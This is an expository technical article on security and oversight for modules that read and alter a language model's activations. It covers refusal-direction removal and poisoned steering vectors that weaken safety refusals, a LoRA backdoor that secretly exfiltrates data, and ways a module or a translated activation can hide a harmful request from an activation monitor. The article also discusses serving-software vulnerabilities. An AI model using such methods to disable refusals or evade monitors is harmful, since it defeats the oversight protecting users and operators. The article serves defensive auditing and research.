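# Security and oversight when external modules write into a language model's activations

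## How a separate module reads and changes a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes a long series of intermediate vectors of numbers, called activations or hidden states, which users never see. Some AI systems attach a separate component, called a module, that reads these vectors while the model runs and changes them before the computation continues. The model whose activations it changes is called the host model. A module can be as small as one fixed list of numbers or as large as a second language model.

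People attach modules to make a model more cautious, change its style or language, let it process images, or give it the results of another model's computation. The same access to the model's activations can also weaken its safety training, by accident or by design. The conversation log does not record any of the module's changes to the activations.

### One token on its way through the model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public and easy to calculate with, though it is now old and small. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. For each incoming token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers that becomes the starting value of the token's residual stream.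 Every layer reads from this running vector and adds to it. This picture of a transformer comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and most work on steering still uses it.

One layer amounts to two additions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write them like this, leaving out normalisation and the encoding of word order:

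x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention is the step where information moves between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for each of the 128,000 possible next tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the pass for the new token.

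Because tokens attend only backwards, the keys and values of earlier tokens never need recomputing, and the model stores them in the KV cache. Llama 3 8B has 8 key/value heads per layer, each storing a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. One token therefore takes up 2,048 numbers per layer and 65,536 over all 32 layers. At 16 bits per number, that is about a million bits, while choosing one token out of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits. A cache can therefore hold far more information than the text it came from, and people can't read it as they would read text.

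The effects of a module's changes also stay in the cache after the module is switched off. If a module alters a token's vector at layer 12, the later layers compute their keys and values for that token from the altered vector, and the cache stores them. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, added their vectors only while the model was processing the prompt. In most of their test settings, the answers still took on the intended feature, such as being in Spanish.

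### The forms of writing

The layer and token positions at which a module intervenes are its write point. With h for the activation there and h′ for the activation after the change, the simplest write is an addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a steering vector, a fixed direction, and α sets the strength. The effect of a given α depends on the model, the layer and the vector's scaling, so α alone doesn't show how strongly the module intervenes. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, scaled their vectors to length one and needed α = 100 for Google's Gemma 2 9B but only 2.5 for Llama 3 8B.

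A module can also take a direction away. With v̂ for the vector scaled to length one, removal is

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

The product h·v̂ measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts that component. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and token position so that the direction could not reappear later in the computation. They also proved that a one-time weight edit has the same effect. The edit replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − v̂v̂ᵀW. It requires only a different weight file, rather than a component running beside the model, so someone who looks only for running modules will miss it.

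Both of these apply the same rule to every request. A controller decides case by case. Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, trained a small network that reads the activations of the last third of the layers at the final token of the prompt. Its outputs are an overall strength s and a weight w for each layer, and the write at layer l is

h′ = h + s · w(l) · α · v

with α fixed at 2 and v a precomputed vector that favours refusal. Training pushed s towards 1 on harmful prompts and towards 0 on benign ones. The controller computes s once, from the prompt, and the result then applies to every token of the answer. There are simpler designs as well. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use a rule that measures how strongly a concept is already present and adds just enough of v to reach a target level, or nothing if the activation is there already.

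Adapters work through the weights. The commonest kind, LoRA, dates from 2021 and leaves a weight matrix W frozen while adding the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, a rank-8 LoRA trains two smaller matrices, A and B, with 65,536 numbers in total instead of W's 16.8 million. The adapted matrix computes W′x = Wx + B(Ax), so the adapter writes to activations by adding a vector B(Ax) that depends on the input x. An operator can keep A and B in a separate file or merge them into W, which leaves no separate adapter to find.

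An image encoder is a second network that turns a picture into a series of vectors. A trained projection maps these vectors to the width of the host model's embeddings, and they enter the model's input sequence alongside the embeddings of ordinary words. They need not match the embedding of any word in the vocabulary, so the host model can receive inputs that no typed text could produce.

The last form joins two language models. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, let one model, the Sharer, process the same input as another, the Receiver. A trained network F, the fuser, then combines the two caches layer by layer:

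C′ = C(Receiver) + F(C(Receiver), C(Sharer))

A learned gate controls whether anything gets through at each layer. Training changes only the fuser and leaves both language models frozen. In one timing test, the Sharer wrote an average of 80 tokens for the Receiver when the two models communicated in text, and none when their caches were merged.

| Form of writing | Changes the host model's weights? | Depends on the input? |
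|---|---|---|
| Added vector | No | No, the shift is always the same |
| Removed direction | No, but an equivalent weight edit exists | Only in the amount removed |
| Controller | No | Yes |
| LoRA adapter | Yes once merged; otherwise it runs alongside them | BA is fixed, its effect on activations varies |
| Image encoder | Not by itself; some developers train the host model along with it | Yes, on the image |
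| Merged KV cache | No | Yes, on both models' caches |

None of the six methods adds an instruction to the transcript that would explain its effect on the answer, which may be more cautious or in another language. A reader who compares a steered answer with an unsteered one can only examine the wording. A checksum of the weight files detects a merged adapter or an edited matrix, but it cannot detect anything that happens while the model runs.

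### Computing a steering vector

The usual recipe needs no training at all. Someone collects two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest, runs both through the model, averages the activations of each set at one layer and subtracts one average from the other. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) states it as

v = mean(activations that show the behaviour) − mean(activations that do not)

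*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's short history. In 2023, Activation Addition used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition then averaged over many pairs, which made the vectors more robust. Other methods learn the direction by optimisation or select it from a large dictionary of features, but the difference of means remains the common starting point.

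Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (5, 2) and (3, 4), with mean (4, 3). Two harmless ones give (0, 0) and (2, −2), with mean (1, −1). The difference between the means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If a new request has activation (2, 1), adding half of v moves it to (3.5, 3), close to the harmful mean. Removing the direction instead means computing (2, 1)·(0.6, 0.8) = 2 and subtracting 2v̂, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). This result has no component along v̂, so the model also loses anything else it needed that component for.

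In a real model, the calculation runs over thousands of numbers, and researchers must choose the layer and token position to measure. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed a candidate vector for every layer and every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, and kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts. The vector also reflects any other differences between the two sets, so if all the harmful prompts were longer, v would partly encode length.

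### The refusal direction

Researchers call the vector in this example, harmful minus harmless, the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found one in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests they had nearly always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that this could be dangerous. Some papers reverse the vector's sign and call the result an anti-refusal direction, which suppresses refusal when added.

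Those results are from 2024, and the claim in the paper's title has not fully held up. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety across languages, summarizes two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness, measured at the instruction, from one for refusal, measured just after it. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful when it no longer refuses. Joad and colleagues then computed refusal directions for eleven kinds of prompt, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and benign prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected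 how it refused.

Removal had less uniform effects. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of prompts that were incomplete or asked for things it cannot do. The single direction is still useful for assessing how a module affects safety refusals, which matter most here, but it represents the full range of a model's refusals poorly.

Researchers measure how often refusals fail with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on the requests, the judge and the system prompt, so two rates are comparable only if all three are the same. Arditi and colleagues had a classifier judge the answers to 159 harmful requests. With the refusal direction edited out of its weights, Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6 percent of them when it had its default system prompt and 79.9 percent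 when it did not. Aidakhmetov and colleagues instead used the majority vote of three language models and counted incoherent answers as safe.

### Monitors, thresholds and AUROC

Reading activations is useful without writing anything. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that takes the host model's activations and returns a score for some property, for instance that the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. In its simplest form, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use on Anthropic's Claude models, the score is

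p = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If p exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm, and it may then block the answer or pass the case to a slower and more accurate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues did the latter, and their combined system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic in a trial run.

Probes need little compute because the host model has already computed their input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that its best probe matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Google has put probes against cyber misuse into Gemini. More elaborate probes keep a memory of the conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues,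 2026) describes a recurrent probe with about 350,000 parameters that scores every token. It detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while a language model reading the text detected 72.7 percent. Both were set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations. In a replay of recorded attacks, counting flagged attempts as blocked lowered the attack success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent.

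A detection rate and its false-alarm rate together describe one operating point. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful case scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. But an operator who must avoid all false alarms can flag only scores above 0.7, which catches one of the three harmful cases.

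A probe with a high AUROC can still miss harmful cases when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in the data it was reading. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold chosen for 5 percent false alarms it detected none of 38 harmful cases. The zero is not a precise estimate, because the sample fell slightly short of the study's own minimum of 40 cases. On another task, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64 percent of harmful cases at the same false-alarm target. Gao also notes that false alarms accumulate across checks, so a 5 percent rate per check gives a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a task with ten independent checks. An AUROC is not enough to approve a monitor without a threshold, a false-alarm rate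 and the unit that rate applies to (a token, a request or a whole task).

A module can change the same activations that a monitoring probe reads, which can hide a harmful request or cause a false alarm. Suppose a probe in the two-number model uses v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) as its weights and raises an alarm above 2.3, halfway between the two group averages. The harmful request at (5, 2) scores 4.6 and triggers the alarm. If a module removes the component along v̂ before the probe reads the activations, the score drops to 0 and there is no alarm, although the user typed the same words. The harmless-looking request at (2, 1) scores 2, and adding half of v raises the score to 4.5, which triggers a false alarm. In general, adding αv changes the raw score of a linear probe with weights w by α(w·v). Adding a vector at right angles to w doesn't change the score at that layer, but later layers may mix the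 two directions.

### Why people build such systems

The main attraction of these modules is that they can control a model without retraining it. Ostermann and colleagues compare steering with fine-tuning and prompting and find that it stands out because it takes little computation, is targeted and can be reversed. An operator can apply, adjust or drop a vector immediately, without changing the original weights. These advantages are clearest for difference-of-means vectors. A controller, adapter or fuser needs its own training, and Fu and colleagues used half a million examples to train their fuser, though that is still far less work than retraining two language models. With the fuser, the models answered about 2.5 times as fast as when they exchanged text, and somewhat more accurately.

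This convenience has drawbacks, which Ostermann and colleagues acknowledge even though they argue for steering. Models store many concepts in overlapping directions, so a vector for one behaviour can disturb others, including those learned in safety training. An intervention can also be applied and removed without changing the weights, which makes it harder to establish afterwards what caused an answer and who was responsible. Anyone approving such a system therefore needs to know who can write into the host model, what else changes when they do, and whether anyone can still see the intervention.

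## Listing what can write into the model and who controls it

An operator can protect only the write points it knows about, and no single file lists them all. A merged adapter sits inside the weights, a steering vector may be one line in a start-up script, and some server plugins become active as soon as someone installs them. A review should therefore start with an inventory that has one row for each module and each edit merged into the weights.

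### What to record for each module

The inventory records what each module reads, where it writes, whether its output depends on the input, who trained it, who can replace it, and what privileges its code has on the server. Some of these entries are hard to fill in.

Reading and writing often go through the same mechanism. Many tools use hooks, which are functions that the PyTorch framework calls each time a chosen layer finishes its computation. A hook receives the layer's output and can return a different one. Steering Vectors, an open-source library, uses hooks because they can change any model's computation without changing its architecture. IBM's plugin in *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) both captures internal states for monitoring and alters them for steering. A monitor that runs as a hook therefore leaves activations unchanged only because its programmer wrote it that way, and an update could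 change that. The inventory should list what the code could do as well as what it is supposed to do.

Tests reveal less about a module when what it writes depends on the input. A fixed vector adds the same shift to every request, so a few hundred varied requests give a fair picture of its effects. But a controller or an adapter can react to one topic that the testers never thought to include, and the tests would miss that behavior.

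People other than a module's trainer can often replace it. vLLM, an open-source server for language models, can load LoRA adapters while running. The feature is off by default, and vLLM's *Security* guide calls it "not a secure operation" and advises operators to restrict it to trusted administrators. The guide also lists an address for updating the model's weights that requires no API key even when the operator has set one, because the key protects only some of the server's addresses. If strangers can connect to such a server directly, the inventory has to include them among the people who can change the model. The guide recommends placing a proxy in front of the server to forward only requests for approved addresses.

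Privileges cover everything else the module's code can do, such as reading files or opening network connections. Installing a single package can change them. vLLM loads every general plugin it finds into each worker process unless the operator restricts the list. The research plugin *vLLM-lens* registers itself as a general plugin when installed, according to its PyPI page. Callers can then add fields to a request that supply a steering vector or ask for activations in return. Unless something in front of the server removes those fields, anyone who can send a request can also write into the model.

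### What an attacker needs

Attackers can supply the data behind a module, supply the module itself, or reach the internal states of the running system. Each route requires different access and leaves different evidence.

A data supplier can influence what is written into a model without accessing the victim's machines. Aidakhmetov and colleagues assume an attacker who has the host model's weights, which anyone can download for open models such as Gemma and Llama. The attacker publishes pairs of example texts with the steering vector computed from them, a recommended strength and a certificate. Users can recompute the vector from the texts and get an exact match, but this confirms only that the vector was computed correctly. If the attacker has poisoned the texts, the correctly computed vector weakens the model's refusals.

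A module supplier has more freedom, because the file can contain anything the victim's software will load. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who is an ordinary plugin developer with consumer-grade hardware and an account on a sharing platform. The attacker doesn't know in advance which host model a user will run or what the user will ask. Packing versions for several popular models into one download solves the problem of the unknown host model.

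The remaining route requires access to the system while it runs. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents that pass hidden states and KV caches to each other. Their attacker knows each agent's role, can see saved internal states, and can alter a state before the next agent uses it, but can't change the prompts, messages, weights or final answer. They say someone might have this access through self-hosted systems, compromised servers, debugging tools that expose internal states, or outside software that stores or transfers caches. Such access is usually harder to get than an account on a sharing site, but the attack leaves no poisoned file to inspect and no malicious text in the visible messages.

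A customer who can only send text to a closed service usually has none of this access. The company keeps the weights, chooses the modules and computes every activation, starting from the embeddings of known tokens. The customer can still try to use prompts to get past a refusal, but those prompts stay in the transcript.

Customers can supply more than text if a service accepts image uploads or ready-made embeddings. If the service trains adapters on customers' examples, each of those customers also supplies training data. An operator can look up whether the service has these features.

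Shared storage can let one customer affect another's answers. vLLM lets callers give an image their own identifier, and the server reuses its stored result when the same identifier comes up again. If two customers use the same identifier for different images, both get answers based on whichever image arrived first. Someone who guessed another customer's identifiers could therefore substitute an image without any special privileges. The developers advise using random identifiers, or leaving them out so that the server identifies each image by its content.

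### The October 2026 audit of eight steering libraries

Steering libraries load vectors and apply them to a model. Yan and colleagues audited eight of them in October 2026 and sorted the problems into distribution, interface and runtime. The audit takes up one table and a few paragraphs in a paper mainly about a malicious plugin the researchers built, so it is more useful as a list of things to check than as a finished security review.

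At the distribution stage, none of the eight has digital signatures or checks hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, and a signature ties the file to its publisher. Without them, a user can't tell whether a downloaded vector is the one its author released. This finding fits the vectors but not always the libraries. PyPI, the main download site for Python software, publishes hashes for version 1.1.0 of vLLM-lens and a signed statement that links the release to its public source code, but neither covers a vector that the user loads afterwards.

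Once a plugin is running, all eight libraries let it read and write the residual stream at any layer, and none limits the size of the change. All except llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, also give it access to the file system. Researchers want a steering library to reach every layer, so it is a little harsh to call this access a vulnerability. But an operator who wants to confine a vector to layer 12 at a certain strength has to enforce both limits in separate code.

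Yan and colleagues report that, at runtime, the libraries keep no audit logs of their operations and don't monitor the residual stream for unusual changes. A vector can therefore alter answers for months without leaving a record of when it was active.

Their entries for file formats and privileges differ between libraries:

| Library | File format | Can loading run code? | File-system access? |
|---|---|---|---|
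| steering-vectors | Pickle (.pt) | Yes | Yes |
| repeng | GGUF | No | Yes |
| pyreft | Pickle or cloudpickle | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes | Yes |
| llama.cpp control vectors | GGUF | No | No |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and PyTorch .pt | No | Yes |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No | Yes |

Yan and colleagues write that the four libraries based on pickle, a Python file format, allow arbitrary code to run on loading. Their table doesn't quite match this. It marks four libraries as having that problem but lists pickle as a format for only three of them. The fourth, EasySteer, uses GGUF and JSON. The table doesn't mark rotalabs-steer for code execution, although it uses .pt files, which normally contain pickle data. Perhaps someone marked the wrong row, or perhaps the two libraries load their files in unusual ways. The paper doesn't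 explain either entry, so users of either library should check the loading code of their own version.

The runtime findings have a similar gap. The table covers identity verification, input and output filtering, and perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. It has no column for logs or for monitoring the residual stream, so only the paper's text supports the claim that both are missing. The results section names another set of checks and reports that they "fail" in all eight libraries, although a cross in the table seems to mean that a library lacks the check.

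Pickle matters here because a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call any function on the computer. PyTorch's developers explain this in *BC-Breaking Change*, a post about making a restricted loader the default from version 2.6. That loader accepts arrays of numbers and a few other simple types. If rotalabs-steer relies on it, the table may be right about that library.

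OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) records a serious flaw even in the restricted loader. In PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, a malicious file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch's current manual page, *torch.load*, still has the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source." GGUF is safer by design because it stores numbers and has no instructions to execute, but a program still has to read it. The security company Intruder lists a flaw in llama.cpp's GGUF reader that let a crafted file write at least 528 bytes past the end of its allotted memory. The developers had already fixed a similar bug in the same source file but had missed some cases.

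### Flaws in the software that serves the model

Some servers accept embeddings in place of text. This lets customers write into the model at its input, and the server has to unpack the arrays they send. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, vLLM did not check these arrays well enough from version 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. A malformed array could make the server write outside the memory reserved for it, which could crash the server and potentially let the sender run code on it. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), from a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists the severity as 8.8 out of 10.

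The repair took several attempts. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) explains that version 0.11.1 only switched the feature off by default, so the fault remained for anyone who switched it back on. The developers moved to add the missing check, and the same entry lists 0.13.0 as the fixed version. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) reported that the check could fail when the server processed several embeddings at once. That problem affected versions from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0, and its severity rating includes only a limited loss of availability. Operators should leave ready-made embeddings off unless they need them. If they do, they should run version 0.26.0 or later and list every customer with access as someone who can write into the model.

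Transferring caches has caused similar security problems. A flaw in one of vLLM's methods for moving KV caches between machines, in versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, could let an attacker run code remotely. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) rates it 9.8, or critical, though it affects only one configuration with an older engine. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates the same flaw moderate because the software company's products keep these machines on an isolated network by default. Both ratings are reasonable because the danger depends on who can reach the connection, so the inventory should record that too. NVD's *CVE-2025-29783 Detail* describes a flaw in Mooncake, another method of sharing caches, which let attackers run code on all the machines involved.

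States saved to disk need the same care. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) reports that in certain builds of llama.cpp, someone who could write to the saved-state folder could make the server leak parts of its memory into its logs. The vulnerability is rated only medium, but a list of who controls the model may omit people with write access to that folder.

These are ordinary software faults, but an attacker who can run code in the server process can change any activation the server computes. None of the advisories describes anyone using these faults to steer a model.

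### An inventory for an invented assistant

Suppose an insurance company runs an assistant on its own servers, with Llama 3 8B as the host model. The company has downloaded a vector that makes the model answer in bullet points and hired a contractor to train a LoRA adapter on insurance terms. An image encoder processes photographs of damage. An outside supplier's model processes the same conversation and sends its KV cache, which a fuser merges into the host model's cache. A monitor checks for fraud.

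| Module | Reads | Writes | Does the output depend on the input? | Who trained it? | Who can replace it? | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting vector | Nothing | Layer 12, every token | No | Unknown person on a sharing site | The uploader, because the server downloads the file again at every start; administrators | Unrestricted pickle loading in the server process |
| LoRA adapter | Activations at all 32 layers | The same layers, every token | Yes | Contractor | Administrators only; loading at runtime is off | File of numbers, no code |
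| Image encoder | Customer's photograph | 576 positions in the input sequence | Yes | Established AI company | Administrators | Opens customers' files in the server process |
| Received cache | The conversation, on the supplier's machine | Keys and values at all 32 layers, every prompt token | Yes | Supplier | Supplier, at any time and without notice | Network connection to the server |
| Fraud monitor | Layer 20 | Nothing, by design | Yes, its score does | Company's own staff | Company's own staff | Hook in the server process, so it could write |

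The formatting vector ranks first, although it does the least as a module, because its file can run code when the server loads it, and the uploader can swap the file before the next restart. That code could then change everything else in the table, including the monitor. The company can easily prevent this by obtaining the vector in a format that holds only numbers, keeping a local copy and checking its hash at each start. The 4,096 fixed numbers would still come from an unknown source and need testing for effects on refusals, but the vector would drop to third place, behind the received cache and the adapter.

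The second item is the received cache. For a conversation of 2,000 tokens, the merge can change about 131 million numbers in the host model's cache. These numbers differ for every conversation, so there is no approved version to compare them with. The supplier could also retrain or replace its model at any time, and earlier test results would no longer apply.

The adapter ranks third. It too can behave well in tests and badly on one topic, and building one that does this takes few resources. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduces an attack in which a 35 MB adapter, trained on 270 examples, makes a model secretly copy confidential drug data to an outside address and then answer normally. The insurance company's adapter ranks below the cache because its file stays the same after approval and administrators can remove it. If the company allowed adapters to be loaded at runtime, the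 adapter might rank above the cache.

The image encoder ranks fourth because customers control only the photographs they send, which the company can store and examine later, and can't replace the encoder. This ranking is debatable, since every customer can send the encoder input, and a company with many anonymous customers might reasonably rank it above the adapter.

The monitor ranks last because the company's own staff wrote it and it isn't meant to change anything. Running it in a separate process that receives copies of the activations would enforce that limit, since the monitor couldn't send altered ones back.

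## Checking whether activations carry over from one model to another

Some modules come from a different model than the one they change. A developer may compute a steering vector on a small model, where experiments take less compute, and use it in a larger one, or may feed one model's hidden states straight into another. The activations need translating in both cases because the two models often have activations of different widths, and even networks with the same design end up with their features in different places when training starts from different random weights. A trained map can convert the activations, and the combined system may then do well on every test of its answers. But a monitor reads the host model's activations, which may be abnormal even when the answers are good.

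### Joining two networks

Researchers study this question with model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015 for image classifiers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take two trained networks, a sender f and a receiver g, and freeze their weights.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep the sender's early layers, f₁, and the receiver's later layers, g₂.
3. Insert a small map T between them, called the stitching layer, and train only this map. It is usually affine, which means T(h) = Wh + b.
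4. Run test inputs through the joined network, g₂(T(f₁(x))), and compare its accuracy with that of the original networks, above all the receiver.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) calls the loss in performance the stitching penalty. If the receiver makes 8 percent errors alone and the joined network makes 10 percent, the penalty is 2 points. The map has to stay simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself and make any two networks look compatible. As a check, Bansal and colleagues also stitched an untrained sender with random weights to a trained receiver. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so their maps were not learning the whole task by themselves.

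There are two common ways to train T. Task loss matching looks only at the final answer:

minimise the average of L(g₂(T(f₁(x))), y)

Here y is the correct label for input x, and L is a loss that grows as the answer gets worse. Direct matching ignores the answer and compares activations. With g₁ for the receiver's own early layers, it is

minimise the average of ‖T(f₁(x)) − g₁(x)‖

The translated activation should be as close as possible to the one the receiver would have computed from the same input. Fitting the map needs no labels, and if the map is affine, this is a least-squares problem solvable in one step.

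*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared task loss matching with direct matching on image classifiers that had the same design but different random starting weights. On one standard network, task loss matching gave almost the receiver's full accuracy, while direct matching did clearly worse and failed at several layers. A developer who cares only about accuracy would therefore choose task loss matching.

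### What a successful stitch proves

Bansal and colleagues concluded that good networks learn similar representations. Their results favoured this view over the opposite extreme, in which every network develops its own incompatible internals. Networks that differed only in their random start could be stitched together with a penalty of at most about 3 points. For stitching a network trained with labels to one trained without, the penalty was at most about 5 points.

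In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues joined every ordered pair of 16 small image networks, 256 pairs in all, at every combination of layers rather than only at corresponding ones. The first sign of trouble was that a late layer of the sender stitched well into almost any earlier layer of the receiver, even a distant one. They had expected each layer to match only one or two neighbours. Perhaps the networks keep more detail than people assumed, or the map only has to pass on the class. Hernandez and colleagues leaned towards another explanation, which they called hacking, in which the map gives the receiver activations it would never compute itself but that still produce the right answer. Their numerical test of this idea was inconclusive.

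Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence for it. They stitched networks to themselves, so each layer should have matched itself best. With task loss matching, only 64 percent of layers did so in one type of network and 24 percent in another, compared with 100 percent for direct matching. They also trained detectors to recognise activations unlike the receiver's normal ones. With task loss matching, the detectors separated translated from native activations almost perfectly for most pairs of layers (AUROC near 1), even though the joined network remained highly accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and began training from a map that changed nothing, which means that training on the task moved the map away from a perfect solution. With direct matching, whenever the joined network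 did well, its activations looked native.

A stitch can also succeed when the sender has had no training on the receiver's subject. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) joined a sender trained only on plain patches of colour to a receiver that recognised handwritten digits with 99.0 percent accuracy. They trained the map on the colour patches, with one of ten colours standing for each class, and the joined network scored 100 percent even though the images contained no digits. The map only had to send each colour to a state that the receiver would assign to one of its ten classes. Random vectors in ten clusters also worked.

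Smith and colleagues also tested networks trained on the same kind of images, as in the earlier work. On images with both a digit and a matching background colour, a sender trained to classify by colour stitched successfully into a receiver that used only shape. Two networks can therefore pass the test even when they solve a task from different evidence. The remaining disagreement is about failed stitches. Balogh and Jelasity accept them as evidence that two networks differ, while Smith and colleagues point out that training may have missed a good map.

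Direct matching can also overstate similarity. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained senders on pictures in which one coloured pixel gave away the class. With every training objective they tried, including direct matching, these senders scored as highly similar to a normal receiver at deep layers. In a stricter test, they started from random noise for each training picture and adjusted it until the sender's activation was almost the same as for the picture. They trained the map on these noise images, using the receiver's response to them as the target, and tested it on real pictures. If the receiver responds differently to the noise and the picture, the map learns the wrong translation. Under this test, the similarity of the pixel-reading senders fell to chance. They tested only image classifiers.

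### Why this matters for monitors

In the two-number model from earlier, a translated activation can produce the correct answer and still fail to trigger a monitor. Suppose the receiver's later layers use only the first number to choose an answer. A harmful request has the native activation (5, 2), and a map trained on task loss delivers (5, −3). Both activations produce the same answer, so the task loss is the same, although direct matching would penalise the distance of 5 between them. A monitor with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 2.3 scores the native activation 4.6 and raises an alarm, but it scores the translated one 0.6 and raises none.

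Unusual activations may also change how a model reaches its answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour once someone intervenes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted such pathways in language models, confirmed that they were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and then trained interventions to produce a particular answer. On a task about gender, when the pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of the successful interventions relied mainly on them. Training for the right answer can therefore find hidden pathways where they exist. Because Liu planted these pathways, the result doesn't show how common they are in ordinary models.

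Good task performance therefore doesn't show that the receiver's internal states are normal. Experiments directly support this, though mostly with image models. A monitor trained on normal states may also misread translated ones, but this is an inference, because none of the stitching studies above ran a safety monitor on translated activations.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a probe on Pythia 70M, a very small language model, and used it to read activations translated from the larger Pythia 160M. Averaged over eight classification datasets, it was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. This result is reassuring, but they trained the translation map to match activations directly, the two models came from the same family, and the probes classified ordinary text. A map trained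 on task loss could do worse, and average accuracy doesn't show how many harmful requests a monitor would catch at a low false-alarm rate.

### Probes, vectors and corrections between language models

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of affine maps, one in each direction, with an extra penalty that made the two undo each other. They then let one model begin the computation and another finish it, and measured how well the joined model predicted the next token. Lower loss is better:

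| Sender into receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small into medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B into 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B into 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

With GPT-2, the joined model was about as good as the weaker of the two. Feeding the small Gemma model's activations into the large (9B) one gave worse results than either model alone. The large model alone typically gave the correct next token a probability of 9.4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the joined model. Yet translating the small model's activations up and then back down again raised its loss only from 2.52 to 2.53. The map had kept nearly all the information the small model needed, but the large model still couldn't use it well. A supplier who demonstrates only the round trip therefore hasn't shown that the large model can use the translated activations.

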